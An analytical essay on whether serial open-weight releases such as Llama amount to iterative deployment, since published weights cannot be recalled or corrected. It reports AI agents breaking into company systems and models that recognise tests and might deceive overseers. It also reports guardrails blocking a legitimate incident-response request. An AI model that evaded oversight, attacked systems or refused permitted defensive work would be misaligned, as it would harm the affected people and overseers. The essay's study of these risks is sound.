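# Open-weight release and iterative deployment: whether a model that cannot be recalled can still be corrected

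## What iterative deployment promises and what publishing weights gives up

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in small steps, watching what happens with each one, and using what is learned to correct that system and shape the next. OpenAI treats it as a principle of its safety work. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the trained model itself, and anyone can download it, run it and change it. Meta released its Llama language models this way, also in small steps, from LLaMA in February 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. But Meta can't take a model back once people have copied it, so it isn't obvious whether the series is a kind of iterative deployment or only resembles it in its release dates.

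### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A trained language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights, suitable computers and a modest amount of code can run the model without further help from its developer.

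In hosted deployment, a developer keeps that file on servers it controls and lets people use the model remotely. A user types into a chat application, or a program sends a request through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software call on another), and the server computes an answer and sends back only that answer. Some hosts also sell customised versions. Other developers publish the weights, and a few also publish the training code and data. Llama falls between hosted deployment and full release. Meta published its weights under a restrictive licence but kept the training code private, which is why Bengio and colleagues call such models open-weight rather than open source.

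Downloading a model is easier than running it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Much smaller models run on a personal computer, but many people who want a large open-weight model rent machines in the cloud or use a company that hosts it for them. An open-weight model can have several hosts, and its developer may control none of them.

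Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. It takes far less data and computing power than the original training, and methods that adjust only a small part of the model need even less computing power. People use it to adapt a model to legal drafting or to a language that the developer neglected. They can also use it to remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that it can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Hosted models that offer fine-tuning share this weakness, but the host runs the job on its own machines and can refuse it or shut off the resulting model.

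### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI set out the case for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it had to keep learning by deploying weaker versions, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, it argued, so planning without real-world experience was hard, and a tight loop of deployment and feedback would work better while the stakes were still fairly low. It also argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write rules.

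Two other passages in the 2023 statement conflict. OpenAI wanted public standards for when a developer should pull a model from production use. It also wanted more people to use AI, and listed open-sourcing models and offering them through its API as ways to achieve that. But no developer can pull an open-sourced model from production use, and OpenAI did not address this.

Two years later OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) tied iterative deployment to a view of how AI progresses. If AGI were to arrive in a single jump, present systems would be useful only for practice, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their powers warrant. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019, when it at first held back GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one. The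 company said iterative deployment was meant to improve understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands, though the last is not a safety reason. It conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said briefly that developers who share weights widely should first consider how a malicious party could modify the model, including by fine-tuning. This safety work comes before release, whereas the rest of the doctrine leaves much of it until afterwards.

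Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025). Whether that burden of proof is reasonable depends a good deal on the consequences of a mistake. A host can reverse a mistaken release, at least for future use, but a publisher of weights would be applying the same lenient test to a decision it can't undo.

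In 2026, OpenAI's statements put more emphasis on being able to stop a deployment. In April, its chief executive restated the company's commitments in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes iterative deployment in that statement as one part of safety, alongside a society-wide effort at resilience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, gives the fullest account. During limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and "the ability to pause or roll back ...". OpenAI's *Managing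 frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, again lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the ways to manage risk up to and including deployment.

That same week Altman defended the policy in public. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relaying a *New York Times* story in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), reported his view that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality. He was answering questions raised by incidents in which OpenAI agents broke into several companies' systems, and he described those incidents as lessons. His defense is less reassuring the more harm one expects from the next incident.

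### The premise that there is only one try

Much of iterative deployment's appeal to optimists is that it seems to answer an older, bleaker argument. The version usually cited is in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that above some level of capability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the error. Alignment means making sure that an AI reliably has goals its makers can live with, and on this argument people have to get it right on what he calls the "first critical try".

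Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems can teach us all sorts of things, but he worries that the lessons may not carry over. Some problems may not appear until a system is already dangerous. For example, a model that deceives its overseers only once it can get away with it gives them little to study beforehand. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, distinguish Before, when researchers must align an AI that is not yet able to kill them, from After, when that alignment must hold under different conditions. The passage is reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

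Carlsmith (2024) questions the premise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. He ties the critical try to the first moment when an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He thinks it may be possible to prevent any single AI from ever gaining this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system, though he finds it harder to rule out for a group of AIs that could coordinate. He also notes that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working first in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. On this account, the main question is whether such settings exist for AI.

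Optimists think that lessons from safe systems carry over to dangerous ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post on "oneshotness" collected remarks to this effect from alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Sam Marks. Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach a lot about alignment. Marks adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would leave some chances to iterate. Another commenter replied that nobody disputes that we will learn something, and that the question is whether we will learn enough. This seems right, and it means that the two sides disagree about how much carries over, which neither measures in that exchange.

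Yudkowsky (2026), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), illustrates the limits of a repair mechanism with NASA's Viking 1 lander. The lander had operated on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had foreseen that something would go wrong and had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent one to manage the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a channel for patches eases the underlying problem without removing it, because an error can break the channel itself.

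That applies to hosted models too. If Yudkowsky is right, a developer with full control of its servers still faces a critical try, and a capable enough AI might interfere with the controls. Hosting helps with the earlier tries, and the optimists' case depends on having many of those, each followed by a correction. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2025) openly relies on this. Under the plan, developers would test and adjust a model repeatedly until warning signs stopped appearing, keep monitoring it after deployment, and go back to an earlier step if substantial signs of misalignment turned up. Going back is straightforward when the developer runs the model, but once people have downloaded copies, the most the developer can do is make a better model and hope that they switch.

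### Five functions, and which of them survive publication

The statements above combine several things that a developer can do separately. Under iterative deployment, a developer promises to take steps small enough to learn from, observe how people use each system, repair it while it is in use, withdraw it if repair isn't enough, and apply the lessons to the next system while society has time to adapt. Together these make up the correction loop. The table shows how much of each a developer keeps under the two kinds of release.

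| Function | Hosted model | Open weights, once people have copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small steps | Yes | Yes, though others can extend a step by fine-tuning |
| 2. Observing use | Yes, through the developer's own servers | Partly: local use is out of sight, but outsiders can study the model closely |
| 3. Repairing the deployed model | Yes: one change can reach every user | No: the developer can offer a new version, and users can ignore it |
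| 4. Withdrawing the model | Yes: the developer can switch it off or block a user | No: removal from download sites only makes copies harder to find |
| 5. Carrying lessons forward and giving society time | Yes | Yes, from a thinner record of use |

The first row covers decisions made before release, where the two kinds of developer are in the same position. In September 2026 OpenAI declined to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. A company that publishes weights could have made the same choice, but it has less control over how large a step in capability a release turns out to be. Bengio and colleagues observe that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, and anyone with the weights can attempt some of these. A developer who wants to publish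 a small step has to allow for what other people may add to it.

Observation is the row in which publishing weights has a benefit as well as a drawback. A host can monitor requests, limit their rate, and identify and block users, as Solaiman and colleagues describe, though this reduces those users' privacy. Nobody can do this for a model that people run on their own hardware. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own customers, but the developer sees the resulting data only if the company shares it. However, publishing weights lets many more researchers test a model for flaws, and some research, such as the study of a model's internal workings, often needs the weights. A researcher with the weights may find a vulnerability that the developer missed, though the weights won't show how many people are using the model for fraud.

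Solaiman and colleagues list a stable version of the model as a benefit of local hosting, and changes without notice as a drawback of APIs. A hospital that has tested one version has good reason to want that stability. But it also means that the developer can't change the hospital's copy to fix a problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

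Withdrawal fails for the same reason, though not completely. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. It does little against a determined one, who can use a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Delisting therefore reduces a model's reach but does not end its use everywhere, as a recall would.

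The last function depends more on pace than on who holds the weights. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) speaks of making it possible for the world to slow frontier development when needed, so that resilience, safety and alignment can keep up. A developer of open-weight models can also wait between releases and use what went wrong with one model to change the next. But it can't withdraw the earlier model, which stays in circulation while society adapts.

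After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't repair or withdraw the copies already taken, and it can observe less of how the model is used. It can still release models in small steps and apply what it learns to later ones. The optimists' reply to the one-try premise depends on early mistakes being both instructive and survivable, and a series of open releases might teach developers something while leaving each mistake in place. It is an open question whether a practice that keeps only some of the five functions is still iterative deployment in the sense that made people think it safer.

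## The case that a series of open releases is not iterative deployment

The strictest answer is that open releases can't be iterative deployment at all. A developer that publishes weights makes a series of one-way decisions, and making them in small steps doesn't let it undo any of them. The argument goes like this:

1. Some serious flaws in a model come to light only after release.
2. To correct such a flaw, somebody needs power over the released model: the power to change it, restrict it or switch it off.
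3. Publishing the weights ends that power over every copy that people have taken.
4. So each open release is a separate irreversible commitment, however small the step up from the last one.
5. Iterative deployment makes AI safer because developers can correct what they have deployed.
6. So a series of open releases is not iterative deployment.

Different people hold these premises, and some of them would reject the conclusion. For example, OpenAI accepts that published weights cannot be corrected, but still uses "iterative deployment" for its own releases of weights. Step 5 is therefore the most disputed.

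### Flaws that appear only after release

OpenAI and MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, rarely agree about how to make AI safe, but on 27 March 2024 both told a US government agency, in comments it had requested on open weights, that testing before release has limits. OpenAI (2024) repeated a line from the year before, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since research and testing can't predict every way people will use or abuse a model. MIRI (2024) went further and wrote that no method can reliably rule out a dangerous ability even in a finished model. Testers can only try the techniques they know, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. MIRI cited an early instance of such recognition in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that such recognition had become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed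 before deployment.

In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A developer that hosts its model can release it, monitor how people use it and keep investigating such a risk, but one that publishes the weights has to act as if it already knew whether the risk was real.

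Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine it, and they may find some flaws sooner. The release of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. But attackers can examine the model too, and a widely known flaw is useful to them because nobody can fix it in existing copies. Bengio and colleagues add that malicious users may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so one developer's release may also create security work for another.

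### What a developer gives up

OpenAI's comment gives an example of a correction that depended on hosting. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. If OpenAI had published those weights, the groups could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. The company had anticipated this problem in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API partly because it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to be harmful. It also had a commercial reason to prefer hosting, since it said that selling access would help pay for its research.

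The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which collected the comments and had no models to sell, reached the same view in its own 2024 report. It wrote that developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into" what users do, and can neither rescind access nor moderate use. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers that was designed so that no single party could control it. The NTIA notes that legal demands to take down large or heavily used models may have more effect, because these models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Even then, the developer would depend on courts and cloud companies to cut off access, which a developer that hosts its own model can do itself.

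Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain more fully why open-weight models are harder to manage than closed ones. Besides the problems of fine-tuning, recall and monitoring, they note that users can switch off any safeguard outside the model, such as a filter on its answers. An open model often passes through many developers in several countries. Any of them can introduce a fault, and it may be hard to tell who is accountable for the result. Researchers also struggle to find out where the models have gone and how people use them. A developer may therefore never learn of a flaw, and may be unable to fix one it does discover.

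Bengio and colleagues treat irreversibility as one of the key facts about open-weight models. They add that companies that build such a model into their products inherit its flaws. A flaw can then remain in products that don't carry the original model's name, and their users may not know that a corrected version exists.

Toh and Jain (2026) describe a related problem in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A developer evaluates a model and publishes it. Other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and upload the results for others to modify again. The original evaluation provides little information about these descendants, some of which might have failed it, and nobody has to test them before use. Toh and Jain consider this acceptable for weak models, where the worst outcome is limited, but less so as models become more capable.

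Premise 2 has an exception. People can sometimes reduce the harm from a flawed model without changing the model, by strengthening whatever it threatens. OpenAI's comment suggests giving infrastructure operators early access to new models so they can improve their defences, and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. This works if defenders can move quickly enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts they could in biology. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while building a defence would take years even in the best case.

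### Getting it right the first time

OpenAI faced the problem of irreversibility in 2025, when it was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Altman postponed the release in June, citing an unexpected research result, and again in July, the week before the planned launch. The second time, he wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long that would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) reproduces his statement, which explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." He added that this was new for OpenAI and that it wanted to get it right. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

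Altman's reasoning counts against calling such a release iterative. In 2023 OpenAI had defended iterative deployment as a way to avoid having only one shot to get it right. Altman delayed this model because OpenAI did have only one shot with the model's weights. The company could still learn from the release and build a better model next time, but Altman was worried about getting this one right.

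The model came out in August as gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, more than 3 million times a month. They contrast it with GPT-4o, a hosted model whose April 2025 update OpenAI reversed after outsiders found problems.

A host can act even more abruptly than that. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The episode gives businesses a reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off, but it also shows how much power a host has over a released model.

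Hosting preserves this power only while the weights stay secret. MIRI points out that the weights of Meta's first LLaMA leaked, and a leak is as hard to undo as a deliberate release. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025, though they doubt that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers. The comparison is therefore between open release and reasonably secure hosting.

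It also doesn't follow that governments should forbid open release. Amodei says that nobody can withdraw published weights, but he opposes a ban and calls open-weight models a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His company sells access to closed models, and critics have accused it of wanting to restrict open ones to protect its business. But Altman and the NTIA also say that published weights can't be withdrawn.

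### How exposure accumulates

Small steps help because if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a mistake with any one of them should do less additional damage. Similarly, a doctor might raise a patient's dose a little each week and watch for a reaction. This is sensible if the drug leaves the body, because the doctor can stop. If every dose stayed in the body for good, small doses would still be better than a large one, but the total could only go up.

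The chance that at least one release in a series has a serious flaw grows with each release. Suppose, for illustration, that each release independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that somebody finds later. The chance that at least one of five releases has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. For ten releases it is about 40%, and by the fourteenth it passes one half.

A hosted model is just as likely to have a serious flaw, but its developer can end the exposure. Suppose that a developer releases a model every six months, that each has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and that any such flaw is discovered three months after release. If the developer hosts the models and corrects or withdraws a flawed one at that point, the expected exposure is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 months per release, or 0.75 months for five releases. With open weights, the exposure continues. Thirty months after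 the first release, the five models have been available for 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 months, a total of 90 months. The expected exposure is then 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 months, six times as much as with hosting, and it grows by 0.25 months every month even if the developer never releases another model.

These numbers overstate the safety of hosting, because a real host may miss the flaw or fail to fix it fully. They also somewhat overstate the risk of open weights, since most users eventually move to newer models and an old copy that nobody runs does no harm. However, someone who wants a model because of its flaw has no reason to move. The assumption that flaws are independent is also doubtful. One developer's models share data and methods, so serious flaws would probably come in groups. That lowers the chance of finding any flaw in five releases below 23%, but a single discovery could implicate several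 models that are still in circulation.

Risk can also accumulate because of how people judge each release. Policymakers often look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. The NTIA recommends comparing future open models with those already available, since available models are difficult to "un-release". This is reasonable for any single decision, but every release raises the baseline for the next. A developer could publish ten models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and pass such a test every time. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a large one even if each looked acceptable. The NTIA also says that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

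### "No Llama release caused a catastrophe"

Meta released several generations of Llama, and no catastrophe followed. If small steps are meant to show whether it is safe to go further, one could say that these releases did, and that worries about being unable to recall a model are theoretical.

MIRI gave the main reply in its comment. It accepted that AI systems in 2024 probably didn't pose catastrophic risks, but attributed this mainly to their lack of ability, and not much to the developer's safeguards or the way it released the model. If weakness explains the good record, then the record provides little evidence about the safety of stronger models, which developers of open-weight models are trying to build.

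The record is also short. If every release carried a 5% chance of disaster, five releases would still pass without one about 77% of the time. Five clean releases can't even rule out a 40% risk per release at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that risk all five would still be clean about 8% of the time. Nobody thinks the early Llama models were anywhere near that dangerous, but that judgment comes from what we know about the models' abilities, and the absence of a disaster adds rather little to it.

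The record is also incomplete, since the copies still exist and people may get more out of them as techniques improve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* makes this point about Llama 3.1 405B, and adds that "proliferation is immediately irreversible". A release can also do serious and lasting harm without causing a catastrophe. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators, though not Llama models, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

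Scott Alexander makes a better version of the objection in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill few people. Governments would then react, and probably overreact. He also thinks the best closed models will stay about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would give some warning. On this view, society can correct course without any developer recalling a model.

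This may well be right about ordinary crime. But a ban after the first attack would stop further releases more easily than it would remove the copies already on people's computers, so it matters how dangerous those copies are. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that there might be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. He doesn't apply the argument to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would try to give no warning. His argument works for harms that start small and visible, which are also the harms for which a recall matters least.

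### "Learning for the next model is all 'iterative' ever meant"

The other objection is to step 5. Iterating means repeating a process and improving it each time. A textbook publisher can't recall the first edition from readers' shelves, but it is still revising the book when it fixes the errors in a second edition. Perhaps Meta was likewise correcting its models from one release to the next.

The best evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI. In a 2024 comment, the company said it had seen the benefits of iterative deployment "across both product releases and weight releases". It described the practice as gradually putting more capable AI into people's hands and helping society to adjust. That description does not require the power to withdraw a model. The objection is probably correct as a matter of usage, because the company most closely associated with the term has applied it to releases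 of weights.

But in the same comment, OpenAI credits hosting with letting it study and mitigate risks it discovered after release, often in ways that publishing the weights would have ruled out. So OpenAI used one name for both practices but attributed much of the safety work to hosting. By July 2026 it was listing the ability to pause or roll back among the things developers need. The term can still cover both practices, but the safety record of hosted models isn't evidence for open releases.

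Learning also can't do everything that correction does. Suppose that Meta or another developer learns enough from each release to halve the chance of a serious flaw in the next, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on. Over five releases, the chance of at least one serious flaw would be about 9%, compared with about 23% if each release had a 5% chance. That is a large improvement and a good reason to learn as much as possible, but more than half of the remaining risk comes from the first release, and later lessons can't reduce it. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) points out that safety improvements don't apply to earlier models.

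The textbook comparison fails at the same point. Readers with the first edition mostly want to avoid its errors, so they have a reason to buy the second. But a person who wants a model's dangerous advice has a reason to keep the version that gives it, so a developer of open-weight models can't rely on the users who worry it most to switch to a corrected one.

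## The case that the series itself is the iteration

Defenders of open release mostly argue that safety does not depend on correcting every copy of a model. If it did, a person who kept an old model for its dangerous advice would be a serious problem. In their view, the developer corrects problems in later models, and society strengthens the things models could affect, such as the software they could attack and the filters that sort their output. Nobody can change the old copy, but it becomes less effective as defences improve.

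Meta described Llama in roughly these terms. When it published the first two Llama 3 models in April 2024, Meta (2024) said it was embracing the open-source ethos of "releasing early and often", so that people could use the models while they were still in development. Programmers who work this way publish unfinished software because outsiders will find faults that its developers missed. Meta was still training a much larger model, which it published about three months later, so outsiders could study the smaller models before Meta released the largest. If they had found something alarming, Meta could have kept the largest model on its own servers, though it could not have recalled the smaller ones.

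Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with the larger model in July 2024. He expected scrutiny to deal with accidental harm, since anyone can test an open model. He argued that governments and big institutions can use their greater computing power to check deliberate misuse, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation. Neither safeguard depends on a developer recalling a model.

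### Whether old copies become less dangerous

In an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Zuckerberg said that a hacker who traveled back a year or two, knowing every security hole discovered since, could break into pretty much any system. Conversely, many owners will have closed the holes that a hacker's two-year-old tools can find. Zuckerberg himself concluded that someone with a weaker AI will have less success against a system protected by a stronger one.

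If he is right, counting every month that a flawed model stays available as equally bad overstates the harm. If the danger from an old copy halves every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the total over all future time equals about 17 months at full strength (12 ÷ ln 2). With a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the expected harm is about 0.87 such months per release. A host that fixes the flaw after three months still causes only about one-sixth as much expected harm, but the expected harm from any one open release does not grow without limit.

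The ceiling exists only if somebody keeps improving the defences, and some harms can't be patched the way software can. An image generator from 2023 that makes sexual pictures of real people works just as well on a photograph taken this year.

### LeCun's jet engines

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released the early Llama models, thinks AI will become safe the way other machines did. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that developers will build systems about as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, rather than reach superintelligence in a single event, and will learn how to give them guardrails along the way. Sometimes a guardrail will be wrong and the system will do something unexpected, and they will correct it, in what he called a "very progressive, iterative design". Engineers refined turbojets for decades, without discovering a general principle that makes them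 safe, until a plane with two engines could fly halfway around the world. LeCun finds it ridiculous to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill everyone, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing present worries about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

This directly contradicts Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical try. But aviation is an awkward comparison for defending the publication of weights, because refining aircraft includes withdrawing them from service. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and airlines couldn't carry passengers on it again until Boeing had changed it. If Boeing could have made the improvements only in its next aircraft, flying would be a good deal less safe.

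LeCun didn't rely on Llama being easy to control, either. He told Fridman that language models are not controllable, and that he expects guardrails to work in a different kind of AI, which would choose its actions by optimising an explicit objective. He tolerates open language models because he thinks they are weak. He also thought human-level AI was at least a decade away and probably much more, leaving plenty of time for refinement. He has since left Meta but has not changed his mind about the danger. In a 2026 speech, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called it "very widely overstated".

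However, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. At that rate, there would not be decades for fine-tuning.

LeCun has another argument that suits open models better. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* paraphrases him as saying at a 2026 conference that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too. "Fixed" is generous, but spam filters work well, and because they are on the recipient's side, they work regardless of which program the spammer used or whether anyone could have recalled it. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulative AI in the same way. This is plausible for any threat that has to pass through a point the defender controls.

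### A balance of power

LeCun's assistants protect people only if they are about as capable as the attackers' systems. Zuckerberg has since made this sort of parity central to his case. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win bad cases, but he expects courts to become fairer if everyone had one. Likewise, he argues that someone who alone had superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had it, they would use it to harden every system. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which the leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

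The best reply to the complaint that open release is irreversible is that closed control could be irreversible too. A company that alone controlled a superhuman system might be as hard to dislodge as a downloaded file is to recall, so withholding the weights isn't obviously the cautious choice. A host that can correct a model can also decide what counts as an error. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of a closed model alone decides how it may behave, while other people can modify an open model to behave differently. If a host changes a model for the worse, its customers can only complain or leave.

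But equal access produces a balance only where defence is about as easy as attack. Defenders have to close every weakness, because a hacker needs only one. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power, which may be enough for software. Biology is harder. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2024 what would happen if bioweapons weren't like computer security, Zuckerberg replied that he didn't know that everything in the world was like that. In his 2026 essay, he suggests controlling the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, and approving new treatments faster. These are sensible measures, but they don't depend on everyone having a powerful model.

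Many copies of a model may also provide fewer checks than their number suggests. If a billion assistants run on a handful of base models, a hidden flaw could affect most of them at once. Kapoor and colleagues think that customised open models would fail in more varied ways, which helps if the customising alters the flaw. The balance could also break down, according to Zuckerberg, if a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computers outmatched everyone else combined. He proposes building enough computing capacity to devote most of it to people's own goals. Publishing weights does little to help with this, since someone with the weights still needs the computers to run them.

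### The comparison with open-source software

Zuckerberg's favourite precedent is open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. In a 2026 essay, he credits its security to the many people who find vulnerabilities, harden the systems and "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". He made the same point in 2024, saying, "The world can get upgraded together pretty quickly."

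Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, and supports open weights. His *Responsibility follows control* (2026) describes how the Drupal project handles a vulnerability, a process that can be compared with correcting a model.

1. *Somebody finds a flaw.* Outsiders can read a program's code, and they can probe an open model, though usually without the training data that some investigations need. More eyes help in both cases, but they see less of a model.
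2. *The developer prepares a fix.* Drupal's security team keeps the flaw private in the meantime. A model developer can do that too, although it has to retrain the model and can't simply replace a faulty line.
3. *The developer publishes the fix and tells people to upgrade.* Nothing important differs here.
4. *Users install it.* The owner of a website wants the patch because otherwise a stranger could break in. Someone who uses a model to write malware wants the copy that still agrees to help.
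5. *The flawed version stops mattering.* A criminal gains little from running an old, insecure copy of Drupal at home, because the attack works only on sites where other people still run it. An old model with weak safeguards is useful to the criminal at home.

The comparison fails at the fourth step because a hole in Drupal endangers whoever runs Drupal, whereas a model that will help with an attack endangers somebody other than its user. Zuckerberg conceded part of this in 2024, when Patel objected that anyone can undo safety fine-tuning. "That's true", he said, and he expected people acting in bad faith to strip out the safeguards. His 2026 sentence about upgrading doesn't distinguish those people from everyone else.

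For most users the comparison still holds. If a model writes insecure code, invents legal citations or follows instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page, the person running it suffers and has a reason to switch to a better version. Such flaws probably account for most of a model's everyday failures. A series of open releases can correct them, though somewhat more slowly than a host would.

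Simon Hedlin would extend this to protections against misuse, arguing in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that American developers could quickly spread new safeguards around the world through new releases. The safeguards would certainly reach people who always want the latest model. A criminal would have to choose between an old model without them and a stronger one with them, and might choose the stronger one, at least if the safeguards were hard to remove.

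Open models also help defenders protect their own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent ran on OpenAI models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the security team first asked two hosted Claude models to analyse the attack logs, but Anthropic's guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

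Zuckerberg cites this case, but he says Hugging Face patched vulnerabilities, whereas the company itself reported detecting and analysing the attack. Hugging Face also distributes open models, so it had reason to publicise the episode. The case is still a good example of a defender who needed a model that nobody else could restrict, though GLM-5.2 would have complied just as readily with requests from an attacker who had the same logs.

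### Judging a release by what it adds

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, offer a procedure for finding out. An analyst first names the threat and the people who would carry it out, then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences are already in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure, they judged six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six, on its own, had shown that open models increase the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

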